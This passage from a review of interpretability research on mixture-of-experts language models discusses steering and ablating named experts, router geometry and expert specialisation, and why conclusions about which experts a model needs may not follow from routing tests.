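| Block a named expert | Temporal words became 34% less likely and geographic words 23% less likely |
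| Rewrite the geographic expert's output | Geographic words became 46% less likely on relevant prompts |

These changes are relative, so a rise of 321% would take a group of words from a probability of 1% to only about 4.2%. But on prompts chosen to suit the temporal expert, steering raised the probability of temporal words from 17% to 49%, which is a large change in absolute terms.

Steering is still weak evidence about a single expert, because moving a token towards one expert changes its distance to all the others in the layer. The model places tokens and experts in a shared space and selects the experts nearest to each token. Steering towards a temporal and a geographic expert in the same layer reduced the temporal effect from 567% to 41%. With a temporal and a number expert in different layers, it was still 513%. This suggests that effects in different layers roughly add up, while those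 in the same layer interfere. Predicting a model's behaviour from its parts requires taking this difference into account.

Blocking and rewriting are more specific, but the blocking test needs a better control. Blocking random experts had no effect, which is unsurprising because a token uses only about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert is almost always idle. A fairer control would block an active expert with a different name and check whether temporal words become less likely.

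Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that the model rarely selected these experts on the test prompts. Other experts may also do the same work, since the model's number processing falls into five clusters. A name based on an expert's output can therefore be accurate even if the expert has little effect on the prompts tested.

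The researchers come close to a full mechanism for one single-neuron expert. They know what direction it reads, how it transforms the signal and what it writes. They don't have an equally simple account of how thousands of such experts work together. The models are also small, and nobody has shown that larger experts would be as easy to name.

### Specialisation and the geometry of representations

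An expert's inputs may seem to reveal its purpose, but the router could be responding to a simpler resemblance between them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation mostly reflects how a model represents its inputs. At each layer, a token's representation is a list of numbers called its hidden state. A typical router multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to score each expert. If h₁ and h₂ are two hidden states and P is the router's table of weights, then

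‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. The right side is the distance between the hidden states, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch any distance. Similar hidden states therefore receive similar scores. Texts on one subject tend to have similar hidden states, so they tend to use similar experts, even if nobody designed the experts to specialize by subject.

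Different hidden states can also receive similar router scores. If a router's scores don't depend on the second number in a hidden state, (3, 0) and (3, 50) receive identical scores. In measurements of five language models, similar states led to similar scores, while different states led to either similar or different ones. The abstract's claim that similarity of hidden states is both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use is therefore too strong. Similarity isn't necessary, and it isn't quite sufficient either, because a tiny change in score can determine whether an expert is selected.

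Wang and colleagues also examined solutions that 60 language models wrote for 30 competition mathematics problems. Solutions by different models to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly as many as solutions by one model to different problems. Which model wrote a solution therefore mattered about as much as which problem it solved. A researcher who had compared only mathematics with law might have labelled these experts by subject and missed much of what determines their use.

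But explaining how inputs reach an expert doesn't explain what the expert does with them. Experts can learn different functions because they receive different inputs. The geometric account weakens the case for inferring an expert's purpose from routing patterns, but it doesn't weaken evidence from ablations or from changes to the expert's output.

Other studies also distinguish what activates an expert from what it computes. *Beyond Routing* (2026) found that experts in vision models responded most strongly to different images but represented the relations between images in very similar ways. For instance, all the experts separated animate from inanimate things. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures an expert's specialisation both by the tokens it receives and by the words its output promotes. An expert that scores highly on both measures is a better candidate for a subject label than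 one that only receives tokens from that subject.

The expert may also be the wrong unit to label. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks for neurons specific to one subject inside experts that serve several. It compares a subject's share of these neurons in one expert with its share overall. If law accounts for 20% of all such neurons but 50% of those in a particular expert, the ratio is 2.5. An expert can't have a ratio above 1 for every subject, however many specialised neurons it has, so a high ratio doesn't just reflect their total number. For every subject and layer it examined, the study found experts with raised ratios, which suggests that a mixed expert can contain more specialised parts.

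### Conclusions that do not follow

A pathway that goes unused in one test may still support a capability of the model. Wang and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI, and kept only 12 of the 32 experts in its last two layers, choosing those used most on a single paragraph of text. The model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10%. Removing the other 20 experts did substantial damage when the test also included the model's answers, so activity on prompts was a poor guide to which experts the model needed for writing answers.

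The experiments on merged models suggest that a model may also have a second route that it rarely uses. If the supposed experts for gambling stay inactive on ordinary questions, a developer learns only that those questions don't activate them. To find out whether the model can produce gambling content, the developer has to ask for it in many ways.

Two runs can agree on these tests without using the same algorithm. Suppose two models send addition problems through the large expert in layer 2, and both fail when a researcher removes it. One may have memorised a table of sums, while the other calculates them, yet their LPC values and ablation results could be identical. Testing them on problems left out of training would tell them apart, because the model that memorised its sums should fail. Runs can also disagree while using the same algorithm. Two networks could both add by turning numbers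 into angles, but use different values of k or different neurons.

Results from small recurrent models may not apply to large language models. A language model gets no task labels, its experts usually have no memory of their own, and part of its computation happens in attention layers outside the experts. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether their method scales would require larger models and harder tasks.

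Their routing penalty would also have no effect on the choice of experts in many language models, because it depends on differences in size between experts. If all experts in a layer have size s and their weights add up to 1, the layer's LPC is s² whichever experts the router chooses. To create the same pressure, a developer would need experts of different sizes, a skip connection or a separate penalty for each expert.
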